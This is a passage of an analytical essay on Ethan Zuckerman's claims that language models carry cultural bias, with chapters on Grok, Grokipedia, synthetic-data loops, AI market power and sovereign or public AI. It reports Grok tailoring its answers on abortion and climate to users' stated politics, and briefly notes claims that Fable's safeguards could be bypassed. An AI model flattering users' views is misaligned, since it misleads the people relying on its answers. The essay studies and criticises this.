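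The newest evidence complicates this argument. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models to estimate how people would answer ten survey questions, and plotted the results for 40 countries on a map of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. When the researchers named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. So the models contain a good deal of information about non-Western values, but a user has to ask for it. The models did best on Iran, while Japan was among the five worst, even though Zuckerman lists Japanese among the languages with plenty of text online, so the amount of available text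 does not fully explain the errors.

Survey averages also miss local detail. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's uses ChatGPT for writing prompts. It gives him good openings for stories about a young man in London or Paris, but for Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplies generic "developing world" details that would fool an American but not a Kashmiri. This is one writer's experience with one product, but it shows how a model could place India correctly on a chart of values and still lack the local detail to set a story in Srinagar. Zuckerman thinks plausible but generic details are worse than a gap, because readers can notice a gap.

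### Are models stuck in the past?

Daryani and colleagues also came close to testing whether models are "conservative" in Zuckerman's sense. They asked the models about each country without giving a date, then checked which past survey the answer resembled most. The best match was older than the latest survey by an average of 4.5 years for Google's Gemini, 4.7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 6 for GPT and 7 for Claude. When the researchers gave dates, the models understated change. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model estimate showed only 45% to 68% of the actual change.

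The evidence for a lag is weaker than it looks. The method can match a country to its latest survey or to an earlier one, but never to a later one, so random errors also count as lag. If the models were only out of date, they should place countries too low on self-expression, because most countries have been moving towards it. Three of the four models placed them too high, which looks more like the influence of WEIRD authors than of old documents. On the other axis, three models erred slightly towards tradition, as Zuckerman would expect. His best evidence here is that the models understate change.

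### Musk's trouble with Grok

To show that a model's values are hard to change, Zuckerman uses the example of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, who wants a chatbot that agrees with him. When users asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk. According to Zuckerman, Musk's programmers respond to such answers by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and told users it was "instructed to accept as real" the claim that this was happening. xAI soon removed the instruction. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, a staff member acting alone had added it, which makes the incident weaker evidence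 about Musk's own methods than Zuckerman suggests.

He also relies on "How Woke is Grok?", a preprint by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, Rayner gave Grok and four rivals ten polarising statements in five contradictory pairs. One pair put the age of the Earth at 6,000 years and at 4.5 billion years. All five models gave the same verdict on nine of the ten statements, and Grok agreed that Donald Trump is a chronic liar. But Rayner had told each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant", and most of his statements concern facts. The test shows that Grok had not abandoned mainstream science, but it is weak evidence about Grok's values, because people who agree about the age of the Earth can still disagree about abortion.

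The New York Times ran a more useful test in 2025, asking Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive system prompts. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Without xAI's instructions, Grok was close to neutral, like ChatGPT and Gemini. This fits Zuckerman's view that a prompt covers up a model's values without replacing them.

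He also assumes, without giving evidence, that xAI's engineers had tried every deeper method, such as retraining Grok on Ayn Rand, and failed. Musk did want to change the training text, since in June 2025 he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. PolitiFact found that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke is harmless. But rewriting a prompt is fast and cheap, so a company might do it first whether or not retraining would work.

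Later versions of Grok weaken Zuckerman's case. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. He scored the answers that took a position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). In February 2026, Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, but its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. On climate change, Grok 4.3 gave the scientific consensus to users who had revealed nothing about themselves, but took the sceptic's side outright in roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended any of this.

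*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports an earlier test, run within a week of the Copenhagen lecture, in which models rated the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument that treats migration as a form of genetic erosion. The default "Fast" versions of Grok gave it 70 to 75 out of 100. The same versions gave it about 50 to 54 when set to reason before answering, while Grok 3 and Grok 4 gave it 24 to 30. No rival company's model went above 45. All the models answered basic questions about evolution correctly. The Grok models reached very different verdicts even though they presumably shared much of their training text.

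Deliberate retraining can also take little computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave a Polish model extra training on the five demographic groups whose survey answers it reproduced worst, which took under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip. They report that bias fell by 16.8% and that results improved for all five groups. But the group the model did worst on changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. Developers can evidently shift a model's values quite easily, but they have much more trouble limiting the change to the values they intended to shift.

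### Grokipedia

Three weeks after the lecture, Zuckerman wrote about Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Musk had Grok write to replace Wikipedia. *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (Prospect, 2025) compares it with earlier encyclopedias. Diderot's Encyclopédie named its contributors and presented their differing views side by side, while the Great Soviet Encyclopedia was meant to demonstrate the superiority of socialist culture. Wikipedia's neutrality comes from volunteers arguing in public until an article survives challenges from several sides, whereas only Grok can edit Grokipedia.

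Zuckerman also looked himself up on Grokipedia and found a flattering article. It ran to nearly 5,000 words, almost five times the length of his Wikipedia entry. Of its 98 citations, 23 were to his own website, compared with three of 29 on Wikipedia. Wikipedia discourages people from serving as sources about themselves. That rule matters more for Musk, because his account of his own motives can displace what journalists report about him. Grokipedia also treats the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration, far more sympathetically than Wikipedia does.

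The column ends by warning that one man could "overturn established knowledge". This seems to conflict with the lecture, in which even Musk, the richest man in the world, could not make his own chatbot, Grok, reflect his opinions. Both can be true if Musk has failed to change what Grok learned from its training text but can still decide which sources it relies on and what it publishes, though the published article is what matters to readers.

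Grokipedia doesn't simply repeat Musk's politics either. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates whether whoever wrote a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative than their Wikipedia versions, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. The further left or right a politician had voted in Congress, the further Grokipedia moved the biography in the same direction. Wikipedia says that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Grokipedia gave no clear extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money.

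The software cannot fully separate taking a side from describing one. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia because Grok draws on other voices already in its training text, which requires no new values.

### When models learn from models

Zuckerman compares the last step of his argument to an ouroboros, a snake swallowing its own tail. Models write text that goes online, and the next models learn from it, including its biases. Moderation can also pass on biases, though less directly. Meta detects hate speech with a system built on XLM-R, a model that covers about a hundred languages but handles some much better than others. If the system wrongly deletes posts in Burmese, those posts will be missing from future training text. A system that handles Burmese poorly may also leave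 real hate speech online for the next model to learn from.

How strong the loop is depends on the mixture, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose a culture writes 5% of all human text, and a model's output contains only 60% of whatever share the culture had in its training text. If half of each new corpus is synthetic, the culture's share drops to 4% in the first round: 2.5 points from the human half and 1.5 from the synthetic half. It then falls to 3.7% and settles near 3.6%. If 90% of each corpus is synthetic, it settles near 1.1%. In general, the final share is

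h(1 − f) / (1 − rf)

where h is the culture's share of human text, f is the synthetic fraction and r is the proportion that models reproduce.

The culture's share of the corpus stays above zero as long as people keep writing, and it can still change. If the culture doubled its share of human writing, its share of the corpus would eventually double too, but this would take longer the more synthetic text the corpus contained. With half the corpus synthetic, about 90% of the change would happen within two generations of models. With 90% synthetic, it would take four. Lock-in therefore depends on how much new human text arrives, so the loss of newspaper reporters also makes it worse.

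Zuckerman offers no measurements of the loop, and the evidence for its parts is mixed. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models' answers were much more concentrated than those of real populations, which supports the idea that models reduce the share of minority views. Daryani and colleagues, however, found that models mostly preserved the size of the differences between countries found in surveys. AI systems have begun to draw on machine-written reference works. Koch and Posztos cite a count showing that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. But a chatbot that cites a page while answering a question has not necessarily learned from it in training, and developers can choose to leave out synthetic pages or give rare languages extra weight. The illustration is also too optimistic in one respect, because it treats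 human writing as independent of the models. If people draft their own prose with chatbots, the 5% will begin to shrink too.

### Correcting a machine

Yuriy Brun, a colleague of Zuckerman's who spoke at the Amherst conference, objected that machines are easier to correct than people. The example was COMPAS, software used in Florida to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It rated Black defendants as higher risks, which Zuckerman attributes largely to the police having arrested Black people more often. Human judges may be just as biased, but people can run software a thousand times with small adjustments and keep the fairest version, which they can't do with a judge.

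Zuckerman accepted this but replied that it works only where there is data. Nobody knows what a language model would look like if the whole of the Global South had helped write its training text, so there is no target to adjust towards. The Polish experiment supports both men. The correction took minutes, but Czolgowski and Iyasele needed the World Values Survey's interviews with people in the worst-served groups to identify those groups and to see that the errors had moved. If no one had surveyed a community and its members had written little online, errors about it would go undetected.

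Zuckerman answered Eric Gordon's objection about radio by saying that a technology has leanings which people can steer early on. This answer defends his claim by weakening it. In April 2025 he ended up saying that AI tends to preserve existing biases unless people deliberately correct them, which is compatible with what happened to radio. By November he was again calling language models "inherently conservative".

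A better answer would have been that a radio transmitter contains no programmes, whereas a language model comes with its content already inside. This difference makes Gordon's comparison less damaging, and it also makes radio a poorer guide to how long societies have to choose.

### Whose common sense?

Zuckerman admits that the values in today's models are closer to his own than to Musk's. "Hegemony" is an odd word for these values, because Gramsci used it for ideas that kept factory owners in power, and Musk, one of the world's most powerful owners, is complaining that the models' output conflicts with his views. Zuckerman responds by looking beyond American politics. A liberal blogger in Massachusetts and a billionaire in Texas share many assumptions that neither of them notices but that stand out to someone in Jakarta or Srinagar.

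Replacing those assumptions can create other problems. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that less WEIRD models gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that violated human rights, especially on gender. Some models gave answers agreeing that "a husband should always know where his wife is". The researchers judged the answers against the Universal Declaration and charters from Asia, Africa and the Arab world, so the standard was not simply Western.

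Zuckerman would like language communities to build their own models, rather than have one model with the world's average values. He admires Apertus, a multilingual Swiss model, and Te Hiku Media's work with recordings of Māori speakers. A model that a community built from its elders' speech would also be conservative in his sense, since it would exist to preserve part of the past, but he objects to a technology that preserves one group's past and presents it to everyone else as common sense.

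## Who controls AI, and the public alternatives he proposes

Zuckerman expects a few companies to own the AI systems that most people use to learn about the world. The values built into each chatbot would then matter more than if people could choose among many chatbots with different owners. He has suggested refusing some uses of AI, governing the technology early and building public alternatives, though these suggestions are not always compatible.

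### From feeds to answers

Platform power is the control the owner of a social network, search engine or chatbot has over what users see and share. In the Daedalus essay, Zuckerman writes that many people first thought seriously about platform power in 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk ended Twitter's policy against misleading claims about election results and welcomed back users the company had banned.

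Earlier managers had used the same power for other ends. In 2020 the big platforms began removing false claims about Covid-19, to general approval. They then put warning labels on Trump's posts about postal voting, blocked a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and removed Trump's accounts after the Capitol riot of January 2021. Angela Merkel, no ally of Trump's, called the removal "problematic". At Trump's second inauguration in 2025, the heads of Meta, X, TikTok and Google were among the featured guests. The rules had shifted one way and back within five years without users ever having a vote on them.

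A chatbot gives its owner more control than a feed does. The owner of a feed chooses among posts that other people have written, but the owner of a chatbot also shapes the words. Zuckerman explained in his Copenhagen lecture that a system prompt may add hundreds of hidden instructions to a request for a red velvet cake recipe. Some are plainly useful, such as an instruction not to encourage suicide, but xAI also used system prompt instructions in the Grok episode. A Facebook user who misses a friend's posts can look for them, while someone who asks a chatbot a question gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

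### Why the costs favour a few firms

In *AI's railroad to corruption*, a Prospect column of November 2026, Zuckerman concludes that only the best-financed companies can compete to build "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and electricity, if not billions, whereas Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in a college dormitory. Zuckerman cites an estimate by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres for AI will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Spending on railroads was 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, a larger share than canals, electrification, interstate highways or the internet took in their own boom years.

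Developers also need enormous amounts of text. The largest companies took theirs from the web without paying the writers, and can afford lawyers and lobbyists to defend this. Brent Hecht, a Microsoft researcher, reportedly called it "the largest theft of labour in human history" in an internal document, though Microsoft takes a different view in public. Zuckerman favours a compulsory licence, through which Congress would make every developer pay for text, but the companies that had already grown rich on free text could most easily afford it.

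AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers and also have better access to data, skilled staff and customers than other cloud companies. Even Mistral, the leading French AI developer, made a deal with Microsoft.

Zuckerman compares the power of AI companies to that of Gilded Age industrialists. Railroad owners determined which land would be valuable by deciding where to put tracks and stations. They and other industrialists formed trusts that charged monopoly prices, and bribed politicians to ignore this. He expects AI companies to have a similar "hidden influence over our choices" once most people use AI to find information.

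The comparison with railways fits AI companies' political influence better than their prices. A farmer with one railway line nearby had to pay whatever it charged, but a chatbot user can switch in a minute. In Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), Zuckerman notes that Anthropic took market share from OpenAI this year. Competition does less to limit hidden influence, because users don't leave a product over a slant they can't see.

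The end of the AI boom would not necessarily loosen the big firms' hold either. Railroad speculation helped cause the panics of 1873 and 1893, and Zuckerman mentions the fear that AI could cause another. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, the former telecoms regulator Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals after such a crash unless regulators act first.

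### Saying no

In a July 2023 column, Zuckerman proposed refusing to use harmful technology. The Berkman Klein Center's *Want to stop harmful tech?* includes a passage in which he asks people to worry less about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, and more about what happens "when we outsource decisions about human lives to machines". He wanted to shrink the systems that harm the most vulnerable. For example, a court could stop using COMPAS, the software that scores defendants in Florida.

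In October 2024 Zuckerman recommended an "Amish approach". Amish communities decide together which machines to accept and on what terms. Many Amish will ride in a car but won't own one. In July 2025 he wrote that an AI-enabled world is not inevitable. Yet four months later, in Copenhagen, he said, "I don’t believe we are going to escape the rise of AI". He thought that too much of the global economy was at stake and that investors were pursuing "a world without workers".

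These statements are compatible if they concern different decisions. The companies will go on building large models, but a court, a school or a welfare office can still decline to use one, just as the Amish could limit their use of cars without abolishing the car industry. In the Daedalus essay, however, Zuckerman says it is unclear whether any institution has the power to halt society's adoption of powerful AI. That is harder to reconcile with the Amish approach, which is entirely about adoption. Perhaps he means that people can refuse particular uses and still fail to stop the general trend.

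Refusing to use AI also does the least about the harms that worry Zuckerman most. A newspaper that refuses can still lose readers to AI summaries, and someone who never uses a chatbot still votes in the same elections as people who rely on one. A country would need a law to refuse on everyone's behalf, and that law would be a form of AI regulation.

The record of people leaving platforms is mixed. Many left X after Musk took over, and Bluesky briefly topped the app download charts in November 2024. But traffic estimates in the Daedalus essay give X 4.5 billion monthly "visitors" (this must mean visits, since 4.5 billion is over half of humanity), against 148 million for Bluesky. A boycott worked much faster in 2025, after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission suggested that ABC stations might lose their licences for carrying Jimmy Kimmel's show. Customers cancelled, or threatened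 to cancel, streaming services from Disney, ABC's owner, and Kimmel was back on the air in less than a week. Unlike people who dislike AI in general, those customers had one simple demand and a company that could meet it at once.

A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it agree to "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually applies to Chinese telecoms companies, and Trump told the rest of the government to stop using its products. Anthropic has challenged the decision, and one federal appeals court has ruled for it and another against. According to Zuckerman in Prospect, the stance probably won the company some customers. It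 did limit how AI could be used, but it depended on one chief executive's judgement, and a successor could drop it.

### Governing AI early

Zuckerman hopes that AI will get better rules than social media did, because the public began arguing about it much sooner. His example is New Jersey's exercise on All Our Ideas, a site that shows visitors two statements and asks which matters more. Visitors can also add their own statements. After enough votes, the software estimates how often each statement would beat a randomly chosen rival and ranks them by that score. A lobbyist gains nothing by submitting the same comment 50,000 times, though a well-organised group could still recruit voters. The exercise also gave residents no power over the companies that make AI systems.

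Early rules will also rest partly on guesswork, because the evidence will be thin. In May 2026, when Facebook was 22 years old, Zuckerman wrote about the lawsuits against social media companies and doubted some of the claims of harm. If people still dispute what social media did to its users, they are unlikely to agree about the effects of chatbots within his ten-year window.

American attempts to govern the platforms have gone badly in other ways. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how platforms moderate political speech. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts to examine more closely whether the laws violated the First Amendment. A law on what chatbots may say would probably raise the same question.

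The US government got further with TikTok. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the American business or lose access to the country's app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The law changed who controlled the platform but did not reduce the platform's power. The buyers announced in January 2026 include Oracle, whose controlling shareholder, Larry Ellison, is reportedly close to Trump, and Michael Dell, another Trump supporter. 43% of Americans under thirty get news from TikTok, and watchdogs are now checking whether its recommendations have begun to favour the right.

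Public ownership of shares could go wrong in a similar way. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) discusses a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies pay a 50% levy in shares, on the grounds that they built their models from everyone's culture. Trump liked the general idea and promised that the public would become "very rich". Zuckerman wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to go public, could each be valued at $1 trillion or more. At $1 trillion each, half of both companies would be worth about $2,900 per American, while Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per Norwegian.

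Zuckerman raises the possibility in his column that such a fund would mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that owned half of a company would lose money whenever it fined the company, delayed a product or helped a competitor.

### Middleware

Zuckerman has also worked on middleware, outside software that sits between a platform and its users and lets them control their own feeds. It can reduce a platform's power without changing who owns it. Zuckerman (2026), *Recent Writing, as of March 2026*, mentions "Improving Social Media with Middleware", a paper he wrote with Isaac Brickman from research for Brickman's undergraduate thesis. Zuckerman's own middleware project, Gobo, collects posts from social media and lets users decide whom and what they hear from most. Users keep their contacts, but the platform no longer has sole control over which posts they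 see first.

Middleware needs access to a platform's content, which the platform's owner can refuse. In 2024 Zuckerman sued Meta to establish his right to release a tool that would let Facebook users unfollow everything at once. A judge dismissed the case as premature because the tool did not yet exist.

The paper with Brickman is about social media, and middleware carries over to chatbots only in part. A feed is a list of existing posts that outside software can reorder, but a chatbot's answer has no such list behind it. Middleware could put the same question to several chatbots and show where their answers differ, or add the user's standing instructions to every question. It could not remove the company's hidden instructions or change what the model learned in training. The closest idea in Zuckerman's writing on AI is his hope that ChatGPT or Claude might one day be in dialogue with models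 that language communities have built for themselves.

### Te Hiku Media and Apertus

His favourite example of such a community is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand. It has worked since 1990 to put te reo Māori, the Māori language, on the radio, after the government had suppressed the language for decades. This work produced thirty years of recordings that nobody could easily search. Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian technologist married to Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explained to gatherings of elders how a speech-to-text model works. After the wider community consented, Te Hiku held a contest to see which traditional canoe-racing team could record the most phrases.

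Zuckerman says 2,500 speakers recorded 300 hours of Māori in ten days, about seven minutes each, producing 200,000 labelled snippets. The model trained on them transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. If that figure counts words, about one word in twelve is wrong. That is accurate enough for finding a recording but not for quoting it, and volunteers can correct the mistakes. The project also supports a language-learning app that lets young speakers compare their pronunciation with that of elders.

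Zuckerman admits that Te Hiku's collection is probably too small to produce a large language model with present methods. At 150 words a minute, 300 hours of speech contains 2.7 million words. Even 10,000 hours from the radio archive would contain 90 million, and developers train large models on trillions. More widely spoken languages have a milder form of the problem. Zuckerman says Indonesian, with some 200 million speakers, has enough text online for machine translation but not enough to contribute much to a language model.

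The usual workaround is to train an existing model further on local text. This costs far less, but the community inherits whatever values the original developer's text contained, which Zuckerman wanted to avoid.

Apertus is an example of what a richer country can build from scratch. Swiss public institutions developed it as an open model, with particular attention to Romansh and Swiss German. Although it was designed to be multilingual, only 40% of its training text is in languages other than English. Zuckerman takes the figure as a sign of how dominant English must be elsewhere.

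He suggests that AI able to draw on Māori, Malagasy and Indonesian knowledge might be less brittle and more creative than today's. He relies on research by Scott Page and others, who found that teams with varied styles of thinking solve many problems better. The research concerns people, and Zuckerman has no test showing that it applies to models. Te Hiku is more convincing as an example of a community that chose a narrow task, agreed to the method and kept control of the result, none of which required a model that could compete with ChatGPT.

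### Sovereign AI and the June 2026 order

Sovereign AI means systems that a country builds or runs on servers and data it controls. Zuckerman thinks Trump has done more to promote it than any technology adviser could. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave the full version only to selected organisations, such as Google and the Linux Foundation, to help them repair their software. Everyone else got a safer version called Fable 5.

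Zuckerman writes in Prospect that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The government said it acted because users could bypass Fable's safeguards and reach the more powerful tools. It dropped the restrictions less than three weeks later. Zuckerman suspects a grudge over the quarrel with Hegseth motivated the order. He also thinks Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were partly publicity and had made the model sound dangerous.

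Whatever the motive, a foreign government that had built its services on Claude could have lost them for weeks over a dispute it had no part in. Zuckerman adds that the dependence goes beyond AI. The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project found that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet control 85% of Canada's cloud computing, and close to 70% in most countries.

Zuckerman hopes countries such as Canada and France will train models on carefully chosen national texts and archives, so that the models reflect national priorities. On the September podcast, he and colleagues discussed what a uniquely British AI might look like.

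### What a national model would fix

Cost is the most obvious objection. A country that wanted to match the best models would have to spend roughly what the leading companies spend, and spend again each time those companies moved ahead. Few governments spend that much on public information. The Trump administration withdrew a little over $1 billion from American public broadcasting in July 2025, and one frontier training run can cost as much.

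Countries can save most of the money by starting from an open model, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, though they trail the leading American systems by some months. Zuckerman therefore accepts that sovereign AI is likely to rest on Chinese code. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a copy that runs on a ministry's own computers, so such a copy would have solved the problem of 12 June. However, the model would reflect the values of its Chinese developers and their training text rather than those of the country using it. The computers would probably also use American-designed chips, whose export the Commerce Department can restrict.

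State control is the more troubling objection, and Zuckerman's own work supports it. In the Daedalus essay, he describes how CBS's parent company paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump that most legal experts thought had no merit, while the company needed government approval for a merger. The same administration would oversee an American national chatbot. One of Zuckerman's students is studying the Modi government's crackdown on independent cultural producers in India. A model that reflected India's official values might provide more information about Srinagar than ChatGPT does and still be no help to a Kashmiri writer.

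Zuckerman calls AI a "government-funded public good" when he describes the sovereign AI movement, but at the end of the essay he asks for "citizen-led" infrastructure, which leaves room for public funding without government control. Britain pays for the BBC through a compulsory licence fee and keeps ministers out of its newsroom. A public AI service would need at least that much protection, because bias in a private conversation is harder to spot than bias in a public broadcast.

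Many countries may not need to own a model. To guard against a sudden loss of service, it is cheaper to contract with several suppliers and design software so that one model can replace another. A company abroad that could switch from Claude to a French or Chinese model would have lost little in June. A second American supplier would help less, because the Commerce Department could restrict both on the same day. Using several suppliers also doesn't change whose values the models reflect, unless the suppliers differ in that respect.

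In March 2025 Zuckerman argued that no country can manage alone, which seems at odds with the many national AI projects. The two would be easier to reconcile if a group of democracies shared the most expensive part by paying for one open model, and each then trained a copy on its own texts and ran it on its own machines.

### Public media

Zuckerman returns to the subject of broadcasting in a recent post, "Public Media vs. P(dystopia)", in which he reflects on a conference in Montreal. The title plays on "p(doom)", shorthand in AI circles for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The organisers of Attention's *Democracy, Rebuilt* (2026), held from 21 to 23 October, asked which democratic values people must preserve as AI spreads through government and journalism, and how to rebuild institutions quickly enough to uphold them.

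He argued for digital public infrastructure that same week, at the event with Maria Ressa. DeWolf reports that he said the internet's economic model was flawed from the beginning, because reliance on advertising left private companies in control of essential means of communication. "We need a public sphere based on our values," he said.

In 2020 he contributed to *Our Common Purpose*, a report on American democracy that similarly called for publicly supported social networks. In *Daedalus* he accepts that the second Trump administration would have cut their funding. His proposal therefore has to survive a hostile government, and the history of American public broadcasting suggests that this will be difficult.

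Ressa's organisation, Rappler, offers a different model. After Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against it drove away advertisers, Rappler began building its own messaging platform for direct conversation between people, and has since brought in other news organisations from Southeast Asia. It did this without state help while Ressa was fighting a series of legal cases.

Public services also have to attract people who are not thinking about democracy. Zuckerman concedes that most lives do not centre on politics, and admires Front Porch Forum, an email network for Vermont towns where neighbours mostly post about second-hand goods and lost pets. People were already reading it for these everyday notices when it became important during the floods of 2023. The next year it worked with Vermont's public broadcaster to collect several hundred comments from each county, which the broadcaster used to decide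 which election issues to cover. A public chatbot would have to become a similar habit while competing with free products from some of the richest companies in the world.
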